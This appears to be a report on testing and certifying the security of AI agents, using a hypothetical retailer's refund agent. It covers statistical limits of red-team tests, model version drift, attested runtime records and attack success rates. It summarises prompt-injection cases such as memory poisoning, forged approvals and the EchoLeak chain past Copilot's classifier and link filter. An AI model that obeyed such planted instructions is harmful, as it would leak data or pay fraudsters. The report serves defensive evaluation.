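Severity scores handle the problem less well. OWASP publishes AIVSS, a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents, which starts from the score $B$ that a flaw would get in ordinary software, on a scale of 0 to 10. It then adjusts the score for the agent:

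$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10 - B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

Here $F$ is the sum of ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, such as its autonomy, tools and non-determinism. $T$ depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, and $M$ on the strength of the defences. For a flaw with a base score of 6, a working demonstration and weak defences, raising the non-determinism score from 0 to 1 adds about 0.4 points.

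OWASP argues that assessors of non-deterministic agents need to think about probability instead of exploitability, but its scoring formula has no place for a measured success rate. An attack that works every time and one that works once in a thousand attempts could get the same score, so an assessor should report the success rate next to the score. The guidance also gives a "fixed seed" as an example of deterministic behaviour, although Atil and colleagues found that answers still varied when they fixed the seed.

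### What can change after approval

The retailer's approval covers one version of the refund agent, but several parts can change afterwards, and each has a different owner.

| Part | Example of a change | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates or withdraws a version | The provider, and the retailer if the provider announces it |
| Servers | The provider changes its processors or how it groups requests | Usually only the provider |
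| System prompt | A manager raises the refund limit to £200 | The retailer |
| Retrieved data | Someone edits the returns policy | The retailer, if it tracks the document |
| Memory | The agent stores a note that a shopper's claims need no photograph | The retailer, if it inspects stored notes |
| Tools | A supplier rewrites a tool's description | The supplier, and the retailer if it compares versions |
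| Guardrail | The supplier retrains the filter | The supplier, and the retailer if the supplier announces it |

Testing before launch can easily miss attacks that work through an agent's memory, because a new agent has no memories yet. OWASP describes a marketing agent that remembers what people tell it. Over several weeks, an attacker gives it harmless-looking advice about which websites to trust, then asks it to write a blog post using its best sources. The agent publishes links to the attacker's sites. The refund agent would be safer if it kept no memory between complaints and looked up each shopper's history in the order database.

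Some agents can also rewrite their own prompts or change their tools, which makes it hard to say which version anybody approved. The retailer doesn't need this feature and should turn it off.

### Measurements across model versions

A hosted model's performance can change within months. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. The study tested arithmetic on a model from three years ago, so it does not show how much security changes between versions today.

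Larsen's data allow a more relevant comparison, because two of the four models come from successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. The newer model did better on average, refusing 92.5% of the time compared with 81.3% for the older one. But the share of requests that got inconsistent decisions hardly changed, going from 26.3% to 27.7%.

The comparison is limited because the models differ slightly in size, both are much smaller than leading commercial models, and refusing a harmful request is different from ignoring planted instructions. It still suggests that a retailer should look beyond the average when it changes models. A new version that resists more attacks overall may still be vulnerable to some that the old version resisted, and an attacker only needs to find those.

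### Version pinning

Pinning means setting the agent to use one dated version of a model instead of whichever version the provider currently recommends. It prevents the most obvious problem, an agent that switches to a new model overnight, and lets the retailer test the next version before moving to it.

A pin on a hosted model lasts only until the provider withdraws that version. OpenAI's shutdown date for the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 is less than 17 months after its release. The retailer should therefore plan each move well in advance, so that it can delay if the new version performs badly.

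Some things that affect the output can also change while the pinned name stays the same. The provider may move the model to new processors or update the software that runs it. Even the reproducible system that Xin and colleagues built guarantees repeatable results only within one deployment and one version of the server software. Thinking Machines also warns that results can differ between processor types and software versions. The effects on behaviour are probably small most of the time, but the retailer cannot check what the provider has changed.

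Pinning a model version for too long can make security worse. If researchers publish a new attack and the provider trains its next model to resist it, a retailer on the old version stays exposed. Ordinary software has the same problem, but a security patch for a database rarely changes how the database answers normal queries. A new model may resist the attack but also answer questions about the returns policy differently, so the retailer can't safely switch to it without testing.

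A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers can keep much more of the system unchanged. It can use the same model file, software and type of processor for years, and confirm with a hash that the file is the same. But it has to maintain the servers and find its own fixes for new attacks, which would be a lot of work for a mid-sized retailer whose agent answers customer complaints.

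### Regression tests and change triggers

A regression test repeats old tests after a change to see whether anything has become worse. Atil and colleagues suggest regression testing as an alternative to unit tests, which check one small function at a time and are of limited use when output varies.

The retailer should compare the results that matter, such as the amount refunded and any personal data in the reply, instead of exact wording. A test that required identical text would often fail even when nobody had changed the system, given Sonnet 4.6's exact-match rate of 58.5%. The retailer would send each hostile message several times before and after the change, then compare how often each result occurred. Whether a small difference can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of attempts.

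Passing a regression test shows that the new version handles old attacks about as well as the old version did, but not that it has no new weaknesses. A better model might be able to read instructions that its predecessor couldn't, such as ones written in Welsh or hidden in a photograph, so the retailer should add some new attacks each time.

Change triggers determine when to run these tests. The frameworks mostly refer to "significant" or "major" changes, which leaves the company to judge. For the refund agent, a specific list would work better:

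- a new model version, system prompt, tool or guardrail triggers the full set of attacks before release
- a new tool description or returns policy triggers a shorter set
- a wider permission, such as access to gift cards, triggers a new threat model as well as the tests.

Change-based triggers for retesting fail when the retailer does not hear about a change. For example, a change to the provider's servers would not appear in the retailer's change log. One solution is to test on a schedule as well. The retailer could send 50 fixed messages ten times each every night and investigate if the results shift. At a penny per message, this would cost £5 a night. Nightly tests could catch a large change by the next morning, while a quarterly retest could miss a problem for up to three months.

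Triggers also can't work for parts that change constantly. Every complaint adds new text to the agent's input, and nobody can run a full set of attacks for each one. The retailer therefore has to restrict what the text can do, as supporters of limits in ordinary software recommend.

### Evidence from the running system

Since tests go out of date, some practitioners think assurance should continue while the agent runs. The retailer could investigate 20 randomly chosen refunds a day and compare the share of false claims with the share it accepted at launch. This would catch problems that no tester thought of, but only after the retailer had paid some bad refunds, so it works best when a daily cap limits the losses.

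Monitoring depends on reliable records, but agents do not always leave them. OWASP warns that an agent's actions may be spread across several systems and identities, and that a hijacked agent may delete or falsify its logs.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification intended to make such records trustworthy. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would take over the specification from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute worked on it with OPAQUE, and the Coalition for Secure AI will host the technical work.

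A TRACE record combines information about the hardware and software, the policies in force, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used. A digital signature protects the record from later changes. Technology Innovation Institute (2026) describes the record as evidence of what ran and under which policies.

The evidence relies on hardware attestation, which is different from an accountant's attestation. Typically, a processor with a protected area computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider checks the signature using the manufacturer's public certificate, then compares the hash with that of the approved software. If somebody has changed the software, the hashes do not match. The outsider does not need to trust the retailer's staff or cloud company, but does need to trust the chip's manufacturer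 and design.

Suppose an auditor approved version 12 of the refund agent's software with a £100 limit. With records like these, the retailer could show that version 12 and that limit were in force when the agent made a disputed payment in June. In an ordinary audit, the auditor would have to rely on change logs that the retailer's own administrators might be able to edit. Hardware-attested records therefore address the third determinism assumption, that the approved system is the running system.

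They provide much less evidence about how the agent behaved:

| Question about a £90 refund | What a valid record could show |
|---|---|
| Was the approved software running? | Yes, if the software was inside the protected area |
| Was the £100 policy in force? | Yes |
| Did the agent call the payment tool? | Yes, if the record covers tool calls |
| Did the shopper's message contain hidden instructions? | No |
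| Was the kettle really broken? | No |
| Was the £100 policy a sensible one? | No |

If a fraudster tricks the approved agent into paying £90, the payment still leaves a valid record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* fairly calls TRACE a "tamper-proof receipt". A receipt proves that a payment took place, but the retailer still has to find out whether the payment was right.

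If the retailer's software runs in a protected area but sends each complaint to a model hosted elsewhere, the retailer's record can show which service the software called. It cannot prove which model answered unless the provider produces its own hardware-attested record. Reproducible output would also help. Xin and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check a model's answers by running it again if the output varies. With a deterministic system and a record of the exact model and settings, an auditor with access to the same model could rerun a sample of requests and confirm the answers.

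TRACE is also at an early stage. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* labels it a developer preview and warns that later versions may break software written for this one. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the ten weeks after TRACE's introduction in June, but this does not show how many companies use it, because automated systems can download the same package many times. A retailer choosing an agent now could ask the seller about plans for TRACE, but probably won't receive TRACE records yet.

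### What would settle the question

Researchers could answer much of this by testing the same 20 agents, all using pinned, hosted models, for a year. Every week they would send each agent 200 hostile messages, ten times each, for a total of about two million messages over the year. They would have to keep the messages the same so that they didn't mistake better attacks for weaker agents, and record every change that the providers and operators announced. They could also use a separate set of new attacks to measure how quickly the old ones became outdated.

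If failure rates stayed steady between announced changes, most companies would only need to test before launch, retest after each announced change, and test against new attacks as they appear. If the rates often moved without an announcement, a certificate based on one round of tests would be worth little after a few weeks, and buyers should insist on frequent tests of the running agent. The study should also compare decisions on each message before and after a change of model, since new failures may not show up in the average failure rate.

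Providers could make this much easier by publishing a dated log of changes to their models, servers and filters. Researchers could then check whether sudden changes in an agent's failure rate coincided with entries in the log.

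## How much can a limited number of tests show?

Even if the model's provider changes nothing for a year and the refund agent's test results stay up to date, the retailer still has to decide what those results show about messages nobody has sent yet. Unlike the payment form, the agent can pass a test once and fail it on another run.

A few hundred varied tests without a failure can rule out a failure rate above about one in a hundred, which is enough to find common faults and to tell a weak agent from a strong one. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result covers only messages like those tested, while attackers look for different ones. This matters most for the third view, because the value of a certificate based on attacks depends on the quality of those attacks.

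### The limit after a clean test

Suppose the retailer sends the agent $n$ hostile messages and none succeeds. If each message had the same probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

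The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company.

With 900 clean tests, roughly the number KPMG reported for its certified agent, the limit is 0.33%. The retailer therefore can't rule out 33 failures in every 10,000 conversations like the ones it tested. At that rate, an attacker with 200 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

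$$1 - (1 - 0.0033)^{200} \approx 0.49$$

The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 900 tests can't show that.

Whether 0.33% is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. At that rate, 10,000 hostile messages would lead to 33 failures. If each were a false refund costing £80, the retailer would lose £2,640, which it might accept, but it would probably not accept 33 leaked addresses.

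By the same arithmetic, a retailer with 20 clean tests knows less about its system's failure rate than one with six failures in 2,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the first retailer can rule out only failure rates above 14%, while the second can rule out rates above about 0.6%.

The number of tests required grows quickly as the target rate falls. The sample sizes below match Kaur's, and the cost is based on a penny per message.

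| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost of running them | Attacker's chance in 200 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | £3 | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | £30 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | £300 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | £3,000 | 0.2% |

Running 30,000 tests is cheap. The hard part is writing 30,000 messages that differ enough to count as separate tests.

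### Ninety templates with ten variants each

Testers rarely write 900 messages from scratch. They might instead write 90 templates, such as a claim that a manager has already approved the refund, and make ten variants of each by changing the product and the shopper's name. If the agent resists one variant, it will probably resist the other nine, so testing those nine adds little information.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. If each template has $m$ variants and the results within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of tests is

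$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 900 tests count as about 164 independent tests. The upper limit rises from 0.33% to about 1.8%, and the attacker's chance of succeeding in 200 tries rises from 49% to 97%.

Kaur warns that using the effective number in the first formula is only a rule of thumb. A beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, is more accurate. With the same correlation, it gives a limit of about 1.1%. If the variants added no information, the retailer would effectively have 90 tests and a limit of 3.3%. The retailer can't determine from a clean result which figure is right, because 900 identical outcomes contain no information about the correlation. It would have to estimate the correlation by testing an agent that sometimes fails, such as an earlier version.

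Running the same prompt repeatedly causes the same difficulty. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, but counted only prompts. Readers can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce harmful responses, but they can't calculate from the card what share of responses would be harmful, which matters more to users.

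NIST published a method for this kind of data in February. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalised linear mixed models, which let the difficulty of each test item vary. In its simplest form for the refund agent, the model would be

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + a_i$$

where $p_i$ is the failure rate on template $i$, $\mu$ sets the overall level and $a_i$ measures how much more or less dangerous that template is than average. Keller and colleagues show that such models can estimate the difficulty of each item and separate the sources of variation. This would help the retailer decide what to do next. If three templates cause nearly all the failures, engineers can work on those three. If failures are spread thinly over all 90, a tighter limit in the payment software is probably a better use of their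 time.

### Attackers who choose their messages

The formulas treat the tests as a random sample of the messages that the agent will receive. This is reasonable for mail from honest shoppers, but attackers choose their words to defeat the agent. Suppose the agent obeys any instruction that seems to come from a courier, and none of the 900 tests mentions one. The agent can pass them all, yet an attacker who discovers the weakness will succeed nearly every time. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of messages sets no limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester can justify a link between them.

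Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most of the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The retailer could start its own by saving the hostile mail it receives.

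The US AI Safety Institute, now NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how much more often tailored attacks succeed. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reported on tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. American and British testers then developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks that they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and it also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, which it was not designed for.

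Defences also tend to fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. It tailored attacks to each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning or human testers, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences based on prompting let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past the most resistant of four filters 71% of the time.

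Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A retailer could object that nobody will use days of computing time to steal £80. This objection has some force for a small shop, but it is weaker if one attacker can find a working message and sell it to others, who then need no skill or computing time of their own.

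The number of failed attacks is therefore limited evidence of a system's security. After about 6,000 attempts failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) wrote that they give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but only for further attempts by similar people using similar methods. Willison credits AI companies with making injection much harder, but still advises against using a system in which an attack could do irreversible damage.

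### How to count a campaign by skilled testers

If a skilled tester sends 100 messages, each based on the agent's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages aren't independent tests. A second trial requires another tester to start again without seeing the first tester's notes.

One trial may not sound like much, but a good campaign can be stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a team of testers breaks into a weak agent, and $q_0$ the probability that it breaks into an acceptably strong one. If $n$ separate campaigns all fail, the odds that the agent is weak change by a factor of

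$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose the team breaks into 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones, and the retailer initially thinks its agent is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the team fails to break in, the probability that the agent is weak falls from 50% to 10%. If a separate team with the same success rates also fails, it falls to about 1%. Kaur compares this with a fixed test in which a weak agent fails one prompt in 1,000 and a strong one fails half as often. The agent would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a row to provide as much evidence as one team's failed attempt.

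If the team also breaks into 85% of strong agents, one failed campaign lowers the probability that the agent is weak only from 50% to 40%. A high success rate therefore does not make a team's failure informative unless the team is worse at breaking into strong agents than weak ones.

These probabilities are invented for illustration, and few buyers know the real ones. Kaur suggests measuring $q_1$ with a positive control, a system with a known weakness. The retailer could give its testers two copies of the refund agent, one with a faulty rule about gift cards, without telling them which is which. If they miss the planted fault, their failure to find anything in the other copy means little. According to Kaur, AI companies often build suitable systems but almost never report how often their testers find the known weaknesses.

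### Success after many tries

Many reports give the success rate of a single attempt, although a real attacker can often try again. NIST tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

Attacks on Anthropic's models are also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none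 of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

These rises are large, but smaller than the formula for independent tries predicts:

| Test | One try | Several tries | Prediction if every try had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
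| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

This is probably because some targets are much easier than others. If attacks succeeded on 9.4% of attempts in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%, but no number of attempts would raise the average above 50%. The 49% figure for the refund agent therefore applies to an attacker who sends a new, randomly chosen message each time. An attacker who keeps resending a message that the agent always ignores will do worse, and one who learns from each reply will probably do better.

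Two large public competitions show how AI models hold up when hundreds of people repeatedly try to make them break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that ran for a month in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then tested 19 models with 4,700 of the best attacks. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked on some model, so they were much stronger than an ordinary fraudster's first attempt.

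The other competition used newer models and was harder for attackers, who had to cause a harmful action and also hide it from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. A company that saw only the 0.5% might think Opus 4.5 was almost safe, even though persistent attackers could misuse it in about a third of the situations tested.

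Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so attackers did not seem to run out of ideas. A few attackers produced many of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attacks that worked across several models and scenarios with small changes, and four of the families each came from a single person. One family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A retailer that hires two testers may not get anyone that skilled.

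Participants in the competition could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which made attacks easier than they would usually be. But they couldn't continue an attack over several turns, as a shopper exchanging messages with the refund agent can.

Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive, particularly because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the attackers as adaptive. If each scenario is one independent trial, the upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%, so the same attackers might still succeed in about one in 43 similar scenarios. Showing that the problem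 is solved would require many more scenarios and more than one group of attackers.

### What an attack success rate counts

Two attack success rates may look comparable even when they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" or on measurements of low validity. The published results contain many examples, several of them within a single test.

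| Choice | Example | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to divide by | Dziemian and colleagues: all attempts, or only those that participants submitted for judging | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| What counts as success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: a harmful action that the agent also hides, or any harmful action | 8.5% | About 16% |
| How the attack arrives | GPT-5.6 Sol: in the chat, or hidden in other content | 0.05% | 3.77% |
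| Who attacks | OpenAI's comparison of humans and an automated attacker, by share of scenarios | 13% | 84% |
| Which safeguards are on | Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts: with or without extra safeguards | 57.1% | 78.6% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A retailer that saw only the 0.05% would be badly misled, because the refund agent reads mail from strangers and the higher figure is closer to its situation. The rule for counting success also matters. The retailer loses the same £80 whether or not the agent mentions the refund in its reply, so for Gemini the 16% would be more relevant.

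Studies disagree on whether human or automated attackers succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 people, who together succeeded in every scenario in one comparison, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. OpenAI found the opposite with its newer automated attacker, GPT-Red, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. These tests used different models, scenarios and people, so they don't settle which kind of attacker is better. But they do show that a success rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so a seller can improve its figure either by strengthening its agent or by hiring weaker testers.

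The way a result is presented can also make a large change look small. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. This means the share of attacks that succeeded rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Even a model's name may not identify what the testers attacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that its injection tests include the fallback users will encounter, in which a classifier can send a request to the older Opus 4.8. This makes sense for testing the public product, but a company whose own system handled blocked requests differently couldn't rely on the same figures.

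An average can also combine harmless and disastrous failures. NIST recommends reporting the rate for each harmful task separately, since sending an innocuous email and stealing a user's files count equally in the average. For the refund agent, a single rate might combine an undeserved apology, a false £20 refund and a leaked address, so the retailer needs a separate rate for each.

### Errors by automated graders

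Nobody can read 30,000 conversations, so testers often use a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded. The grader makes mistakes in both directions. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader catches a share $s$ of real failures, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless runs, then the measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = sp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the refund agent fails ten times in 10,000 runs. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would report about 109 failures, of which only nine are real. The measured failure rate would be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. When failures are this rare, false alarms can dominate the result, as they did in Kadadekar's study of refusals.

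Missed failures are more dangerous because they can hide a bad result. If a grader catches only half of the real failures, 900 tests with no reported failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.67% instead of 0.33%. A grader that always misses the same kind of failure is a bigger problem, because running more tests will not help.

Nasr and colleagues point out that graders are themselves machine-learning models, so a message can fool the grader as well as the agent. An automated attacker that is rewarded whenever the grader reports success may learn to produce text that fools the grader without harming anyone. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

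Ordinary software can do much of the grading for the refund agent. A script can compare the payments the agent requested with the ones the policy allows, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the messages were. Dziemian and colleagues used a similar check on tool calls in 39 of their 41 scenarios. They also had a model grade the reply in 34 scenarios, with a pass mark of 7 out of 10. The organisers chose that mark from experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Zou and colleagues let participants appeal against automated decisions to human experts.

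The retailer still needs people or a model to judge whether a reply reveals someone's address or invents a policy. Staff should read a random sample of the runs that the grader passed, as well as those it flagged. If they read 300 passed runs and find no missed failures, the rule of three gives a limit of 1% on the share of passed runs that should have failed. That limit may be higher than the failure rate the retailer hoped to prove, so for rare failures it is better to plant known failures and count how many the grader catches.

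### What a few hundred tests can do

Limited testing still has value, and Kaur explicitly rejects the conclusion that it is worthless. A run of 520 tests, for example, can be informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose an agent fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and a tester considers both rates equally likely. After 520 tests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

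Finding faults takes far fewer tests than proving their absence. If a fault affects one message in a hundred, the retailer has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 299 independent tests. One failure is enough to show that the payment tool accepts a forged approval, and an engineer can then fix the tool for every future message.

A few hundred tests can also distinguish systems with very different failure rates. If an agent built on one model fails 8.5% of the time and an agent built on another fails 0.5%, 200 tests of each would produce about 17 failures for the first and one for the second. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help companies choose a model for an agent, though the ranking may depend on the attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, Opus 4.5 was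 still the most resistant, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest.

Detecting small differences requires much larger tests. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 prompts for each system. If a seller tests two versions with 500 prompts each and announces that it has halved the failure rate, its results are probably weak evidence for that claim.

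Regression tests work for the same reason. If the retailer sends 50 fixed messages ten times each every night and the failure rate jumps from 0.3% to 3%, the expected number of failures rises from 1.5 to 15. A rise to only 0.6% would be impossible to distinguish from chance in one night, though it might become visible over several weeks. Using the same messages before and after a change also reduces the problem of similar templates, because the retailer can compare each message's results with its earlier ones.

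### What a test report should state

NIST has started to write guidance on these matters. When it announced a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it said that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents. In August, NIST (2026) announced another framework, TEVV-Athlon, which companies can adapt to assess many kinds of AI systems, including agents. The guidance on benchmarks is voluntary, so buyers will have to ask for the numbers themselves.

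Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 entries, including the unit of testing, the exact counts and the correlation between similar prompts. The seller of a refund agent could fit the most important information on one page. The figures below are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model version, system prompt 12, three tools, guardrail on, £100 limit on |
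| Fixed tests | 300 templates, each sent ten times |
| What counted as a failure | The agent requested a payment that the policy forbids, even if the software blocked it |
| Result | No failures in 3,000 runs |
| 95% upper limit | 0.1% if all runs were independent; 1% if the repeats added nothing |
| Adaptive tests | Six testers working separately for two days each, with the system prompt in hand |
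| Result | One of the six obtained a forbidden payment request, which the software blocked |
| Positive control | Five of the six found a planted weakness |
| Grading | Payment log for refunds; a model for replies, which caught 46 of 50 planted failures |
| Not tested | Attachments, messages in languages other than English |

This report is much more useful than "3,000 tests passed". The fixed tests found no failures and would have left the buyer fairly confident, but the tester's success shows that this confidence would have been misplaced. The buyer can also see that the software limit worked, that the grader missed four of the 50 planted failures, and that attachments need testing before they are allowed.

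Before testing starts, the seller should set the number of tests, the rule for what counts as a failure, and the pass mark. Otherwise it could stop testing after a lucky run of clean results. The report should also keep first-round results separate from results after repairs.

A clean test does not prove that an agent is safe, whatever else the assessment report contains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

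### What would settle the question

Researchers could check whether failure-rate limits estimated from fixed tests remain accurate against real attackers. They would run 3,000 fixed tests on each of 40 agents that do similar jobs, then publish a 95% upper limit for each agent's failure rate, adjusted for similar test templates. Ten teams with equal budgets would then each attack every agent without sharing notes. After that, the researchers would open all 40 agents to a public bounty for six months and log every attempt.

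If fixed tests predicted failure rates well, the failure rate in the bounty would exceed the published limit for only about two of the 40 agents. If it exceeded the limit for 20 or 30, buyers should stop treating such limits as evidence about attackers and use fixed tests only to find faults and compare versions. The limits might still be accurate for ordinary mail, which the researchers could check with a separate sample.

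The ten teams' results would show how much a buyer can learn from one team's campaign. If most teams broke into the same agents, a buyer could rely on a single competent team. If each team broke into a different set, a certificate based on one company's attacks would leave many weaknesses undetected, and buyers would need several teams. The researchers should also plant known faults in some of the agents, so that when a team fails to break into an agent, they can judge whether the agent is strong or the team is weak.

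## Do certified systems have fewer security failures?

When the retailer asks for a certificate or an audit report, it hopes that sellers who have one suffer fewer successful attacks. That claim needs its own evidence, because an auditor can follow every rule even if those sellers suffer no fewer of them.

There is little such evidence for AI systems. More companies now check AI tools before using them, but surveys can't show whether the checks work. The best published breach figures come from HITRUST, which sells certificates, and they don't separate the effect of certification from differences between the companies that seek it and those that don't. There are also doubts about whether some SOC 2 reports are based on any real examination. A certificate is a reasonable starting point for the retailer's questions, but nobody can yet say how much it lowers the chance of a breach.

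### How many companies assess AI tools first

The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). In the newer survey, 40% said they reviewed their tools periodically and 24% assessed them once. About a third had no process.

The Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries in the autumn of 2025, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives. The previous year's sample, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), had 321 respondents. With random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the 27-point rise would be about six points, so chance alone can't explain it. But neither was a random sample of the world's companies, so some of the rise may come from a different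 mix of respondents.

The question was also broadly worded, asking whether the organisation had "a process in place" to assess AI tools before deployment. A retailer could answer yes whether it emailed the seller a questionnaire or paid outsiders to attack the refund agent for two weeks. The 24% with a one-time assessment may be relying on results for a model version that the provider has since replaced.

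### EchoLeak and the safeguards it got past

Case reports can show what a review would have missed. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a fault they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. An attacker could get Copilot to leak internal data by sending an employee one specially written email, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft finished fixing the fault in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had used the fault to reach customers' data.

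In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack chained several bypasses. It got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions and a safeguard that removed links. An auditor who checked whether these safeguards existed and were switched on would probably have approved both.

McHire, the recruitment chatbot with the password "123456", failed in a much more ordinary way. The table compares how common framework requirements would probably have worked in the two cases.

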